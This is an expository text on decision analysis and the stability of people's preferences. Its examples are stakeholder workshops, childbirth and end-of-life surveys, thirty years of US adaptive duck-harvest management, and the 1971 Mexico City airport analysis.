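Turnover among respondents can change a survey's results substantially even if nobody changes their mind. *Intrapartum Analgesia* compares surveys about pain in childbirth from 2010 and 2020, which different women answered. The share who thought a caesarean was painful rose from 36.2 to 51.7 per cent. But 45 per cent of the women in the first survey had given birth at least once, compared with 78.4 per cent in the second. If about 62 per cent of the women who had given birth and 15 per cent of the others thought a caesarean was painful in both years, the change in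 who answered would account for the entire rise.

A comparison of two groups at one date has the same weakness as the earlier comparison of parents with people who had no children. Harding, George and colleagues (2022), in *Patient Preferences for Outcomes Associated With Labor Epidural Analgesia*, questioned pregnant women at an antenatal visit and a separate group who had just given birth. This is much quicker than following the same women through pregnancy.

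### Three public decisions

Decision analysts have rarely measured the same people's priorities repeatedly during a real decision. Kuller, Beutler and Lienert did so for three public decisions (*Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, 2023). *The role of multi-criteria decision analysis in a transdisciplinary process* (Lienert, Andersson and colleagues, 2022) describes this research as part of a Swiss project and of FANFAR, a project to build a flood-warning system for West Africa. The Swiss water research institute Eawag lists the study under its work on rural wastewater in the canton of Solothurn (*Entscheidungsfindung beim Übergang von zentralen zu alternativen Systemen in der Abwasserentsorgung*).

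For each decision, the researchers held three to five workshops several months apart and asked the participants to rank the objectives. About 100 stakeholders filled in 200 questionnaires. Each person's first questionnaire has no earlier one to compare it with, so the study has only about 100 comparisons between consecutive rankings by the same person, spread over three decisions.

Individual and group rankings of the objectives often changed, and the changes did not steadily shrink from one workshop to the next. The objectives near the top were relatively stable, and stakeholders tended to agree on them. Among people who kept attending, rankings became somewhat more similar. Demographics and personal experience did not explain whose rankings changed, but Kuller and colleagues think that working repeatedly on the same problem may have contributed. When they recalculated the options' scores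 with the changed preferences, the best and worst options stayed the same in all three decisions.

Noise could account for several of these findings. Random errors would be unrelated to age or experience. They also reorder objectives of nearly equal importance much more easily than they displace one that is far more important than the rest, so the top of a ranking would look stable even if every answer contained the same amount of error. With at most 100 people, the study could also easily have missed a modest link between changes and personal experience.

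The convergence among regular participants is harder to attribute to noise. These participants may have persuaded one another or learned the same facts, or people who disagreed with the group may have stopped coming.

Attendance at FANFAR's workshops varied. There were 47 participants in Niamey in September 2018, 48 in Accra seven months later, and 58 in Abuja in February 2020. The pandemic moved the next meetings online, and poor connections reduced attendance at the last one to between 10 and 19 people. Lienert and colleagues report that the composition of the group also changed. A change in such a group's average ranking may therefore reflect who attended, so the individual comparisons matter even though there are few of them.

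### Does practice settle people's answers?

If people discover their preferences by answering questions about them, their answers should become steadier with practice. Economists have looked for this effect in choice experiments, where people choose repeatedly between packages with different features and prices, and researchers infer what they would pay for each feature. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports on three such surveys about beach erosion, given to the same people within six months. Repeating the survey did not make their valuations more stable. The valuations' uncertainty ranges overlapped from one survey to the next, but the statistical models of people's choices differed significantly each time. Respondents who had felt sure of their choices in the first survey gave much steadier valuations than the rest.

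Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet, in *Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests*, gave the same people the same choices three times over two years. At first, the complexity of a choice affected how consistently people answered, but this effect faded, most likely because they learned and refined their preferences.

Practice may therefore make the questions easier to handle without leading people to a fixed set of priorities. The rankings in the three public decisions are consistent with this, since their changes did not steadily shrink either. They are also consistent with fixed priorities measured with a constant amount of error, because each new comparison would contain as much error as the last. Since confident people were found to give steadier answers, the town could ask residents how sure they are of each answer, and take a change more seriously when it comes from someone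 who was sure both times.

### Two weighting methods, more than once

Comparing methods over time is another way to detect noise. In *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016) studied a choice among six options for wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. They measured weights in online surveys, using swing weighting and a hybrid of swing weighting and SMART, and compared the results with those from earlier interviews.

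Swing weighting and the hybrid method gave significantly different weights. Weights changed over time with both, but less with swing weighting, which people found slightly harder. If similar people used the two methods over the same period, their real priorities would have changed by similar amounts. The extra change under the hybrid method would then come from the method itself, so at least part of the apparent change in priorities would be noise. Swing weighting may also contain plenty of error, and its answers may look steadier partly because people remember them better.

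The procedures agreed on broad priorities. Environmental protection and a system that works well always had more weight than saving money. An unconventional decentralised system came first or second in 92 per cent of the surveys and interviews. Random rankings of the six options would have put any given option in the top two a third of the time.

Lienert, Duygan and Zheng conclude that using several methods and repeating them can raise confidence that the results reflect people's true opinions. This is reasonable for the choice of system but less convincing for the weights, because two methods that give different weights can't both be accurate, even if they recommend the same system. The 92 per cent combines first and second places, so it doesn't show how often the decentralised system ranked first.

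### Before, during and after labour

Researchers studying childbirth know roughly when a preference is likely to change, so they can ask before, during and after the change. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. The women preferred to avoid anaesthesia when asked about a month before the birth and in early labour. Their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain during active labour, but a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

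Independent errors would not make a group of women change their preferences in the same direction at the same stage of labour. Without the measurement after the birth, the shift could have meant that the women had learned how much labour hurts. But a woman who had learned this should still know it a month later, so the return to the original preference suggests a passing state, unless she had already forgotten how bad the pain was.

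Discounting could explain the change in preferences, as the study's title suggests. A month before labour, the pain is distant and carries little weight against a wish to avoid anaesthesia. It matters much more once it is immediate, and after the birth any future labour is far away again. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the same kind of switch for money. Projection bias would also explain it, since a woman who isn't in pain may underestimate how much she will want relief. The preferences alone don't show which explanation is right, or which of her preferences a doctor should follow. The question of which preferences to follow also arises in disputes over present and future selves.

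In a panel survey, when people are questioned matters as much as how many times. A researcher who questioned these women only a month before and a month after the birth would have found hardly any change. A town that surveys its residents every five years could miss a sharp rise in concern after a flood if that concern fades within a year.

### What older patients want

*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports a study of frail people aged 65 or over who had recently needed urgent assessment or hospital care. Researchers approached 192 people, of whom 90 agreed to take part and 82, with a median age of 84, answered the first questionnaire. They rated six goals from 0 to 4 at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks.

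Most participants consistently rated five of the goals as important: better quality of life, independence, comfort, support for those close to them, and staying out of hospital. The shares ranged from 68 to 89 per cent. Only 32 to 43 per cent rated extending life as important.

Shares like these can hide individual changes. If 40 per cent of patients call a goal important at two dates, they may be the same people, or half of them may have dropped the goal while an equal number took it up. Separate ratings also don't force a patient to choose between goals. She can give 4 out of 4 to both comfort and staying out of hospital at every date, even if she changes her mind about which she would give up for the other. The researchers did, however, also ask which goal mattered most. Participants in FANFAR showed a similar difference between ratings and trade-offs on a single occasion. In open discussion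 they called having several languages crucial, but they gave it little weight when they had to trade it against accuracy.

Much larger samples are available for simpler questions. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used data from 2012 to 2018 from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Of 5,646 people who had reported on two dates whether their living will included a request to limit treatment, 700 (about 12 per cent) changed their answer.

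Error could account for all of this apparently modest change. If one answer in every 15 was wrong at each date, and the errors were independent, 12.4 per cent of people would appear to have changed even if nobody had. The question is about the contents of a document, so an answer is wrong if the person misremembers what she signed. The survey's figure could also understate real change, since someone may change her mind without rewriting her living will.

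Lou and colleagues suspected that changes in health lead people to change these instructions. A link with health would be evidence that the changes aren't all random mistakes, because we wouldn't expect ordinary slips to be more common among people whose pain has got worse. It wouldn't be conclusive, since illness may also make people answer less carefully.

### Why the best option can stay the best

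In both of the main repeated studies, people's priorities appeared to move while the recommended options mostly stayed in place. Under the weighted sum, one option's lead over another is

lead = Σ weight × (difference between their scores), summed over the attributes.

Moving an amount *d* of weight from habitat to protection therefore changes the lead by

*d* × (difference on protection − difference on habitat).

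The town's small wall is better for habitat and its large wall is better for protection, so a small change in the weights can change the recommendation. As before, raising the weight on protection from 0.60 to 0.70 switches it from the small wall to the large one.

Suppose an engineer designs a third wall that scores 0.9 on expected protection and 0.8 on habitat. It is at least as good as the small wall on both attributes, so no weights could make the small wall better. It beats the large wall unless the weight on protection exceeds 0.91. The weight residents give to protection could therefore vary anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the choice. The choice would be stable because of the options' scores, so the town couldn't use it to judge how stable its residents' priorities are.

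Lienert and colleagues measured this kind of robustness for FANFAR, which had 10 objectives and 11 possible warning systems. They compared rankings of the systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. When they used the highest and lowest weights that members of a group had suggested, tau ranged from 0.86 to 1. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.86 means that only about four pairs changed order. The leading systems relied on features suited to frequent power cuts and slow internet, which were problems for every group.

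The French-speaking emergency managers were an exception. They gave low costs a weight of 0.25, against 0.10 to 0.12 in the other groups, and a consistency check during the same session produced a very different second set of weights. Tau between the two rankings was only 0.31, so about 19 of the 55 pairs changed order. The existing warning system ranked fifth of the 11 under the first set and last under the second.

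The formula that combines the scores can matter more than the weights. All the FANFAR groups rejected the idea that a good score on one objective could fully make up for a bad score on another. The analysts therefore replaced the weighted sum with

value = (Σ weight × score^0.2)^5,

which penalises uneven performance. With two equally weighted objectives, a system that scores 1.0 and 0.1 has a value of 0.55 under the weighted sum but only 0.36 under this formula. A system that scores 0.5 on both has a value of 0.5 either way, so the preferred system depends on the formula. Returning to the weighted sum gave values of tau between 0.53 and 0.86, although the two leading systems kept their places.

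The Solothurn wastewater research ran from May 2016 to March 2021. In *Data for: A participatory multi-criteria decision analysis framework*, Beutler, Larsen and colleagues (2021) report that different stakeholders' preferences could lead to different best options, and that the best options were especially sensitive to the formula. They could still suggest compromises that performed reasonably well for everyone. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kuller and colleagues, who found that disagreement between stakeholders left the best and worst options unchanged. This may be partly because one analysis used rankings and the other used weights.

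### Rankings, dropout and narrow samples

A ranking of objectives is quick to collect at a busy workshop, but it is a poor substitute for weights. If the town's weight on protection rises from 0.60 to 0.70, protection ranks first both times, so a survey of rankings would record no change even though the best wall changes. If the weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the ranking reverses, but the small wall remains best. Rankings can therefore change often even when weights barely change, and an analyst who has only the rankings must choose the numbers that turn them into scores for the options.

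Dropout can create a false trend. Suppose 60 residents give protection a weight of 0.7 and 40 give it 0.5, for an average of 0.62. If half of the second group skip the next survey, the average rises to 0.65 even though nobody's priorities have changed. Comparing only the people who answered both surveys removes the false rise, but it doesn't show whether the 20 who dropped out changed their priorities. This gap is serious in surveys of frail patients, because those who become too ill to answer may be the ones whose wishes changed most.

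The people who join are also unusual. More than half of the frail patients whom researchers approached did not take part, and FANFAR's participants were mainly officials from hydrological services and emergency agencies, not residents of flooded villages. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of this research, found that most studies cover white older people living at home in North America or Europe, and ask about specific treatments. Only four of the reviewed studies looked at general goals of care. All but one of the reviewed studies asked people to rate preferences that the researchers had written in advance, so someone who had come to care about something new would have had nowhere to record it. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) add that research on the stability of such preferences has concentrated on seriously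 ill patients and hypothetical illnesses, with few studies of people in their ordinary surroundings.

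## A programme observed for three decades: duck-hunting rules in the United States

Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules every year using a form of Bayesian decision analysis called adaptive harvest management. The programme provides a record of a government agency's decisions over a much longer period than the Swiss wastewater surveys, which recorded what people said they wanted over a few years. The Service uses a formula to update its beliefs about ducks, but it and the states revise the programme's objectives mostly by negotiation.

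### How the Service chooses the rules

North American ducks migrate along four main routes, called flyways, and the state wildlife agencies along each flyway form a council. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service limits the dates and length of the hunting season and the number of ducks a hunter may take in a day. States then choose their own seasons within those limits.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses a liberal, moderate or restrictive package of hunting rules, or allows no season. It modelled the three packages on the rules of 1979–84, 1985–87 and 1988–93, according to its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). In 1997 it made the moderate and liberal packages more generous and added a very restrictive one. It had expected to use the very restrictive package in fewer than 5 per cent of seasons, and dropped it in 2003 at the councils' request.

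The programme concentrates on mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest, and especially on those that breed in the middle of the continent. For many years it used four models of this population, one for each combination of answers to two disputed scientific questions. The first was whether deaths from hunting are additive, meaning that they come on top of deaths from other causes, or compensatory, meaning that fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters kill some. The second was whether density dependence, the tendency of ducks to raise fewer young when there are more of them, is strong or weak. If it is strong, a population reduced by hunting recovers quickly. Hunting rules should be most cautious if deaths are additive and density dependence is weak, and most liberal if deaths are compensatory and density dependence is strong.

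The objective function for mallards is the total number that hunters take over the long term. A population that dies out yields nothing, so maximising this total requires keeping enough ducks alive to breed. A computer uses a form of backward induction to find the best package for every combination of duck numbers, pond numbers and model weights. Pond numbers are included because mallards breed better when the prairies are wet.

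Each spring, crews in aircraft count ducks and ponds across the northern United States and Canada. The Service compares the count with each model's prediction, gives more weight to the models that came closer, and recalculates the plan. It used to choose the autumn rules after the spring count. It moved the decision about three months earlier to allow more time for public comment, so it now chooses without the current year's count. The 2024 count, for example, determined the rules for the 2025 season. *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States* describes the change in timing.

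### Updating the weights for one year

The rule for changing the weights is Bayes's theorem applied to models. Nichols, Kendall and Boomer (2019), in *Accumulating evidence in ecology*, write it in a form equivalent to

new weight of model *i* = old weight of *i* × P(count | *i*) ÷ Σ [old weight of *j* × P(count | *j*)],

where the sum runs over all the models. P(count | *i*) is the likelihood, or how probable the actual count was if model *i* is correct.

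Suppose the four models start at 0.25 each, as they did in 1995, and make the invented predictions in the table. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 million, and the crews count 7.0 million mallards.

| Model | Predicted mallards (millions) | Likelihood, relative to the best | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, weak density dependence | 7.0 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Additive, strong density dependence | 7.4 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
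| Compensatory, weak density dependence | 7.8 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Compensatory, strong density dependence | 8.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The relative likelihoods add up to about 2.06, so a relative likelihood of 1.00 becomes a weight of 1.00 ÷ 2.06, or 0.49. The starting weights cancel out because they are equal, but the next update starts from the new weights. If the next count gave the same relative likelihoods, the weights would become 0.62, 0.33, 0.05 and almost zero.

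The speed of learning depends on how much error the analysts allow for. If they assumed a standard deviation of 0.25 million instead of 0.5 million, the same count would give the best model a weight of 0.78 after one year. The weights also shifted quickly at the start of the real programme. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, report that by 1996 the two additive models had weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the two compensatory models had practically none. They attribute the sudden shift partly to sources of error that the calculation had left out.

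### What the counts taught

By 2000, the model with additive deaths and strong density dependence had a weight of 0.92. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011) reports that by 2007 the weights favoured additive deaths with weak density dependence. New counts may not explain the whole reversal, because the 2000 and 2007 weights come from different versions of the models. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (Koons, Riecke and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts added correction terms to the models in 2002, because the predictions had differed severely from the data, and applied them to every year from 1995.

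The new weights led to a more cautious policy than in the programme's early years. The policy covers every population size, and ducks were plentiful, so the added caution did not shorten seasons. In 2007 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service estimated the mid-continent mallard population at 9.05 million, and the liberal package was still the best choice in all four flyways.

By 2019, the model with additive deaths and weak density dependence had 72 per cent of the weight, and the model with compensatory deaths and weak density dependence had almost all the rest. But the weights only rank the models, so the leading model may still predict badly. Koons and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that uses no biology and predicts that next year's population will equal this year's. For the years 1996 to 2019, the leading model's typical error was as large as the simple rule's, and its average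 bias, towards predicting too few ducks, was more than six times as large.

The simple rule can't replace the models because it leaves out hunting, so it can't compare one package with another. But a model that forecasts no better than "same as last year" provides little support for the biology built into it. Koons and colleagues also suspect that the evidence for additive deaths is partly an artefact. Harvest rates have tended to change with the density of ducks, and none of the four models allowed crowding to affect survival. Crowding may therefore have caused some of the deaths that the analysis attributed to hunting.

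The Service has since replaced the four models with an integrated population model, which fits several kinds of data together. These can include the spring counts, reports from hunters who shoot banded ducks, and the ages of the birds hunters kill. Analysts now estimate how far hunting reduces survival and how strongly crowding reduces breeding, so they no longer have to choose between additive and compensatory deaths. New data narrow the uncertainty about both effects. Models also supply estimates for 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic stopped the counts.

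The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service calls the new model a reliable representation of the mallard population and compares it with counts going back to 1974. But analysts fitted the model to such counts, so matching them is an easier test than predicting future counts.

### Whether to experiment

The programme learns passively. Each year the Service chooses the package that best serves its objective and learns what it can from the next count. Under active learning, it would sometimes choose a package with a lower immediate value because the result would help distinguish between the models, much as Houlding's shopper buys a banana to find out whether she likes it.

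Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky calculated how much such knowledge could be worth. They first assumed that the Service wanted only to maximise the harvest and could control it perfectly. If it knew which of the four models was right, hunters could take 2.49 million mallards a year on average. If it always treated the models as equally likely, they could take 2.40 million. The difference, about 90,000 birds a year, is the most that any experiment could add to the harvest from that fixed policy.

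Johnson and colleagues then repeated the calculation with the objective and packages the Service was actually using. The difference fell to about 20,000 birds a year, associated with about $4 million in economic output. They concluded that passive learning should do nearly as well as the best active policy.

These averages combine very different results for the four models. In the second calculation, knowing the right model made no visible difference under three of them. Under the other, in which deaths were additive and density dependence was weak, it raised the yearly harvest from 1.32 to 1.42 million. The weights later came to favour this model. If it is correct, knowing that from the start would have added about 100,000 mallards a year to the harvest compared with the fixed policy, although passive learning would have achieved some of that gain.

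The result also depends on the Service's objective in 2002, which included a population goal. The Service has since dropped that goal, so the same calculation might now give experiments a higher value.

### The population goal

The goal came from the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, which waterfowl managers created in 1986 in response to falling duck numbers. The plan sets population targets and supports wetland conservation. By 1997 the hunting programme was assigning less value to the harvest whenever the predicted mallard population was below the plan's target, with a greater reduction for a larger shortfall.

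In a simplified example with invented numbers, the target is a population of 8 million ducks, and the value of each harvested duck is multiplied by the expected population divided by that target. Under the liberal package, hunters would take 0.9 million ducks and leave 6.0 million. Under the moderate package, they would take 0.8 million and leave 7.2 million. The liberal package is better if only this year's harvest counts. With the population goal included, the moderate package is better, scoring 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 against 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, even though the predictions are the same.

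The arrangement was a compromise between two programmes with different aims. Officials had doubts about how the programmes fitted together, and by 2007 a joint task group had reported on using the plan's population objectives to set hunting rules. The goal was still part of the mallard objective around 2013, when *Adaptive Management* described the programme.

By 2024 the Service's stated objective for mid-continent mallards was the largest long-term harvest, and it no longer included a target population. The Service's chapter on objectives explains several other changes but not this one. The target was probably removed during a general review, under way by 2022, in which the Service and two flyways reconsidered the objectives as well as the models. Removing it makes the formula allow hunting more readily when mallards are scarce, but it isn't clear whether officials had come to care less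 about the target or had decided that hunting rules were the wrong way to reach it.

### Aiming just below the maximum

Other ducks have their own objectives. The table gives those for the 2025 season, with the package that the calculation recommended.

| Ducks | Share of the maximum long-term harvest sought | Recommended package |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-continent and western mallards | 100% | Liberal |
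| Northern pintails | 100% | Liberal, three birds a day |
| Four Atlantic species together | 98% | Liberal |
| Eastern mallards | 98% | Liberal |
| Black ducks | 98% | Moderate in the US, liberal in Canada |
| Scaup | 95% | Restrictive |

Giving up a little of the harvest can allow a much larger population. The Service uses a logistic model for western mallards and for the four Atlantic species. If the weather never varied, and ignoring some refinements, the harvest that such a population could sustain each year would be

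*r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the population, *K* is its size without hunting, and *r* is its maximum growth rate. The harvest is largest when *N* is half of *K*. It is still 98 per cent of the maximum when *N* is 0.57 of *K*, which means 14 per cent more ducks. At 95 per cent of the maximum there are 22 per cent more. Managers call such a point a "shoulder" of the curve. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024), representatives of the Mississippi Flyway mention another attraction, which is that a shoulder might make the rules change less often.

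A target of 98 per cent thus indirectly brings population size or the steadiness of the rules into an objective that counts only ducks killed. The target doesn't show how much officials value either one.

### When the season must stay open

An objective that adds up the harvest across years does not account for hunters' dislike of a year without hunting. A closed season followed by a harvest of 1.2 million ducks scores higher than two years of 0.5 million each. In 2003 the flyway councils asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. The Service agreed because its analysis suggested that closures above that level were unnecessary for a sustainable harvest and that keeping the season open would have a negligible effect on other ducks.

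Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of the mid-continent population, so the limit had to change. Analysts first subtracted Alaska's 1985 population, which gave a limit of 5.25 million. In simulations, this made closed seasons 70 per cent more frequent in the Mississippi and Central Flyways. Alaska's mallards had increased since 1985, so the subtraction was too small. The analysts chose 4.75 million instead, because it made the policy perform as it had before the change.

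Officials had lowered the limit to keep the same priorities on a new scale, just as the flood-wall town has to change its weights when the range of an attribute changes. Someone who saw only the two limits might wrongly conclude that officials had become more willing to hunt a small population.

### Learning about the objective

Revising the weights of the models is sometimes called single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, an organisation also revises its objectives, options, models and monitoring methods, and reconsiders who should take part. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, trace both terms to Chris Argyris and Donald Schön and use the duck programme as their main example. In their scheme, managers run the yearly cycle for some time, then interrupt it to re-examine the parts they had taken as given.

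Some of these parts are easy to check against the record. If managers never choose a package, they can drop it. If every model repeatedly predicts the counts poorly, they need new models. Objectives are harder to check because Bayes's theorem can only test hypotheses that predict the data. A model predicts how many mallards the crews will count next spring, but "Hunters would rather have steady seasons than large harvests" doesn't predict any number, so no count can make it more or less probable.

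Williams has nevertheless proposed a formula for updating the weights of rival objectives. It assumes that uncertainty about the objectives is linked to uncertainty about the biology. For example, suppose officials think that maximum harvest is the right objective with probability 0.8 if hunting deaths are compensatory and 0.3 if they are additive. If the two possibilities are equally likely, maximum harvest has a weight of 0.55. If counts then reduce the probability of compensatory deaths to 0.1, its weight falls to 0.35. This update depends on the 0.8 and 0.3 that officials supplied beforehand, and people who disagree about the objective are likely to disagree about those numbers too.

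The Atlantic Flyway comes closest to a working formula. It weights its four species by their importance to hunters in each of three regions and by the number of days people spend hunting there. In 2023 it planned to update these weights with new data. This method captures changes in what hunters do, but officials first had to agree that hunters' activity was the right thing to measure.

Because negotiation is slow, the official objective can fall behind what people want. Williams and Brown wrote in 2018 that managers had come to care more about hunters' satisfaction and participation than about the size of the harvest. At the working group's meeting in 2023, some participants still worried that objectives built on maximum harvest left out hunting opportunity, closed seasons and the rules' effect on the number of hunters. Participants agreed that hunters and Indigenous communities had a primary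 stake in the decision but disagreed about the general public, and a poll of priorities cannot settle that disagreement because someone must first decide whom to poll.

How far ahead to plan is also a matter of priorities. The formula counts a duck taken in the distant future the same as one taken next year. Atlantic Flyway officials objected that the environment was changing so fast that forecasts even 30 years ahead were probably unrealistic. They had briefly considered discounting future harvests when they designed their four-species plan, but were too rushed to examine the idea fully.

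### Two revisions to the rules

A dispute over black ducks shows that an agreed objective can turn out to be badly written. The United States and Canada had a rule that neither country should take more than 60 per cent of the harvest. Hunting in Canada then declined even under liberal rules, so the calculation led to restrictions on hunters in the United States. Atlantic Flyway officials said they had neither envisioned nor wanted this when they agreed to the rule. The working group's report describes a temporary fix, under which the limit does not apply when either country is already using its most liberal package. The officials may have wanted the same fair division as before, but they had learned what their formula did in circumstances they hadn't considered.

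The northern pintail, a duck whose numbers were close to a record low, led to a more formal attempt to weigh objectives. In November 2023, technical staff in the Mississippi Flyway used swing weighting to compare possible strategies. Most states preferred the one with the fewest closed seasons. That strategy would have kept the season open until the population fell to about 1.0 million, below both the record low of 1.78 million and the sustainable level of about 1.5 million estimated by the new pintail model. The staff had serious reservations about this result and didn't treat it as binding. Their reaction suggests that the exercise gave too little weight to the risk of overhunting or left it out.

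The flyways also disagreed about whether to let hunters take three pintails a day. The Pacific Flyway wanted this option, but the Mississippi Flyway opposed any loosening of the rules while the population was so low. Better predictions of how the rules affect the harvest had made the option look less harmful. The Service adopted an interim strategy for 2025 that allowed three birds. Because the model and the negotiations developed over the same period, the decision doesn't show whether officials changed their priorities or applied the same ones to better predictions.

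### What thirty years without a control group can show

The programme is good evidence that a public agency can keep using Bayesian decision analysis for decades. Its reports record the objective and the predictions, so an outsider can check the forecasts, as Koons and colleagues did, and see when many of the official priorities changed. Most public bodies would not record either so exactly.

The programme's record is much weaker evidence that the method produced more ducks or better hunting. The Service chose packages according to the number of ducks and ponds, not at random, so years with different rules also differed in other ways. The rules also varied little. The seasons from 2002 to 2007 were all liberal, and participants in the 2023 meeting remarked on how long the liberal rules had lasted. Even a switch to the moderate package would have been a weak test. In 2000 the Service expected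 hunters to kill about 13 per cent of adult males under liberal rules and 11 per cent under moderate ones, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlapped.

Weather and wetland conservation changed over the same years. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists attribute recent declines in duck numbers mainly to drought and habitat loss rather than hunting. If they are right, duck numbers are a poor measure of how well the Service has chosen its rules.

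Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, credit the programme with reducing long-standing conflict over hunting rules. This is plausible, since the Service changed its method soon after a political controversy in 1994. But several of these researchers helped to build or run the programme, and plentiful ducks and liberal rules would also have reduced conflict. They thought managers would in future need to study how society values waterfowl and how those values change, which the counts of ducks and ponds do not measure.

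South Dakota and Nebraska have tried to learn about hunters more directly. In a four-year trial, they let hunters choose between two sets of duck rules, and in 2023 South Dakota's senior waterfowl biologist described plans to interview hunters about why they chose the newer set. Simply comparing the two groups would not show how the newer rules affect the average hunter, because those who chose them may differ from the rest.

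### The 2026 count and the new rules

*Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) estimated that the crews' main survey area had 5.9 million mallards in spring 2026, 11 per cent below the 2025 estimate and 26 per cent below the long-term average. Ponds had partly recovered to 4.8 million, 14 per cent more than the year before. Pintails numbered 2.0 million, 48 per cent below their long-term average.

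The mallard figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.75 million limit on closures, because the figure includes Alaska and the limit includes the Great Lakes states instead. In 2024 Alaska and the Great Lakes states each had about 0.51 million mallards, so the two totals were about equal. If the two areas still have similar numbers, the population is well above the level at which the Service could close the season.

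The Service will use the 2026 count in setting the rules for 2027–28. Ducks Unlimited expects it to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways again and to keep the limit of three pintails. If the formula still included the old population goal, a low mallard count would have reduced the value of each duck taken, though not necessarily by enough to change the package.

Resources for the counts have shrunk. At the 2023 meeting, the head of the Service's survey branch reported that operational funding had fallen by 21 per cent since 2015 and that the agency had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. Fewer or less precise counts would slow learning about ducks, and the flyways strongly opposed cuts. Scott Boomer of the Service and Fred Johnson told the meeting that the programme had become rigid and faced an "emerging crisis". The Harvest Management Working Group proposed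 reviving a task force to advise on policy, along with a separate committee on objectives.

At the end of August 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service changed how it issues the rules but not how it calculates them. It had been publishing at least four documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 it finished an average of only seven days before the season opened. Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), it will instead issue a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the yearly calculation requires a change. It will still assess the birds and decide harvest levels every year.

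The Service justified the change by stating that small yearly adjustments to season lengths and bag limits have little effect on how many days people hunt and do not change participation. This may not hold for a closed season or a switch to the restrictive package. But if it holds for the adjustments the Service usually makes, those adjustments can do little to keep people hunting, which is one of the aims managers have wanted to add to the objective.

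## A single decision followed up: the Mexico City airport

The Fish and Wildlife Service can correct poor duck-hunting rules a year later, but a government that builds an airport in the wrong place may have to keep using it for decades. In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the president on how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. The head of the ministry's airports department and the director of its computing and statistics centre led a decision analysis, with help from three American consultants, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) puts the consultants' combined time at 50 working days.

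### Three decades of traffic at two sites

The ministry was considering two sites, Texcoco and Zumpango. The existing airport stood beside the dry bed of Lake Texcoco, and the growing city had surrounded it. Zumpango was about 40 kilometres to the north. Sandford Borins, who studied under Raiffa at Harvard, recalls that the ministry wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango.

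The ministry could also divide the traffic. According to Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, the first model covered the effects of sending different types of aircraft, such as domestic, international and military, to different airports. With three types and two sites, there are eight ways to divide the traffic. If the ministry could choose a new division at each of three dates, there would be 512 plans.

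The analysts scored the plans on six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, reports that they assessed probability density functions for these attributes, which are curves showing how likely different values are. An analyst can sketch such a curve from a few judgements. For example, he can ask an official for a cost that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, and then for the costs that split each half into two equally likely ranges.

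The attributes also had to cover about thirty years, so Keeney adapted them to account for effects over time. The simplest way is to average over the years. Suppose one plan exposes 400,000 people to heavy noise for fifteen years and nobody for the next fifteen, while another exposes 200,000 people throughout. Both average 200,000 people a year. Scoring them equally means treating noise in 1999 as exactly as bad as noise in 1972, which is a judgement about priorities made before anyone has discussed weights. The average also discards the dates. If residents later became less tolerant of noise, an analyst who had kept only the averages couldn't tell which plan they would then like less.

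### One formula for six attributes

Keeney and his colleagues assessed a utility function for Mexico's Director of Airports. Keeney lists the study among the applications of theorems that limit the possible form of such a function. For three or more attributes, the theorem has two conditions:

- For one chosen attribute, the official's trade-offs between it and any other attribute do not depend on the levels of the rest.
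- His attitude to gambles on the chosen attribute does not depend on the levels of the others.

An official who would accept more noise in return for shorter journeys, but only if the airport were very safe, violates the first condition if noise is the chosen attribute. If both conditions hold, the utility function is either the weighted sum or

1 + *K* × *u* = (1 + *K* × *k*₁ × *u*₁) × (1 + *K* × *k*₂ × *u*₂) × …,

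with one bracket for each attribute. Here *u*₁ is the score on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and *k*₁ is its scaling constant. The constant is the utility of a plan with the best level of that attribute and the worst level of all the others. Unlike weights, the constants need not add up to 1. *K* adjusts for this, so that a plan with the best level of everything still has a utility of 1.

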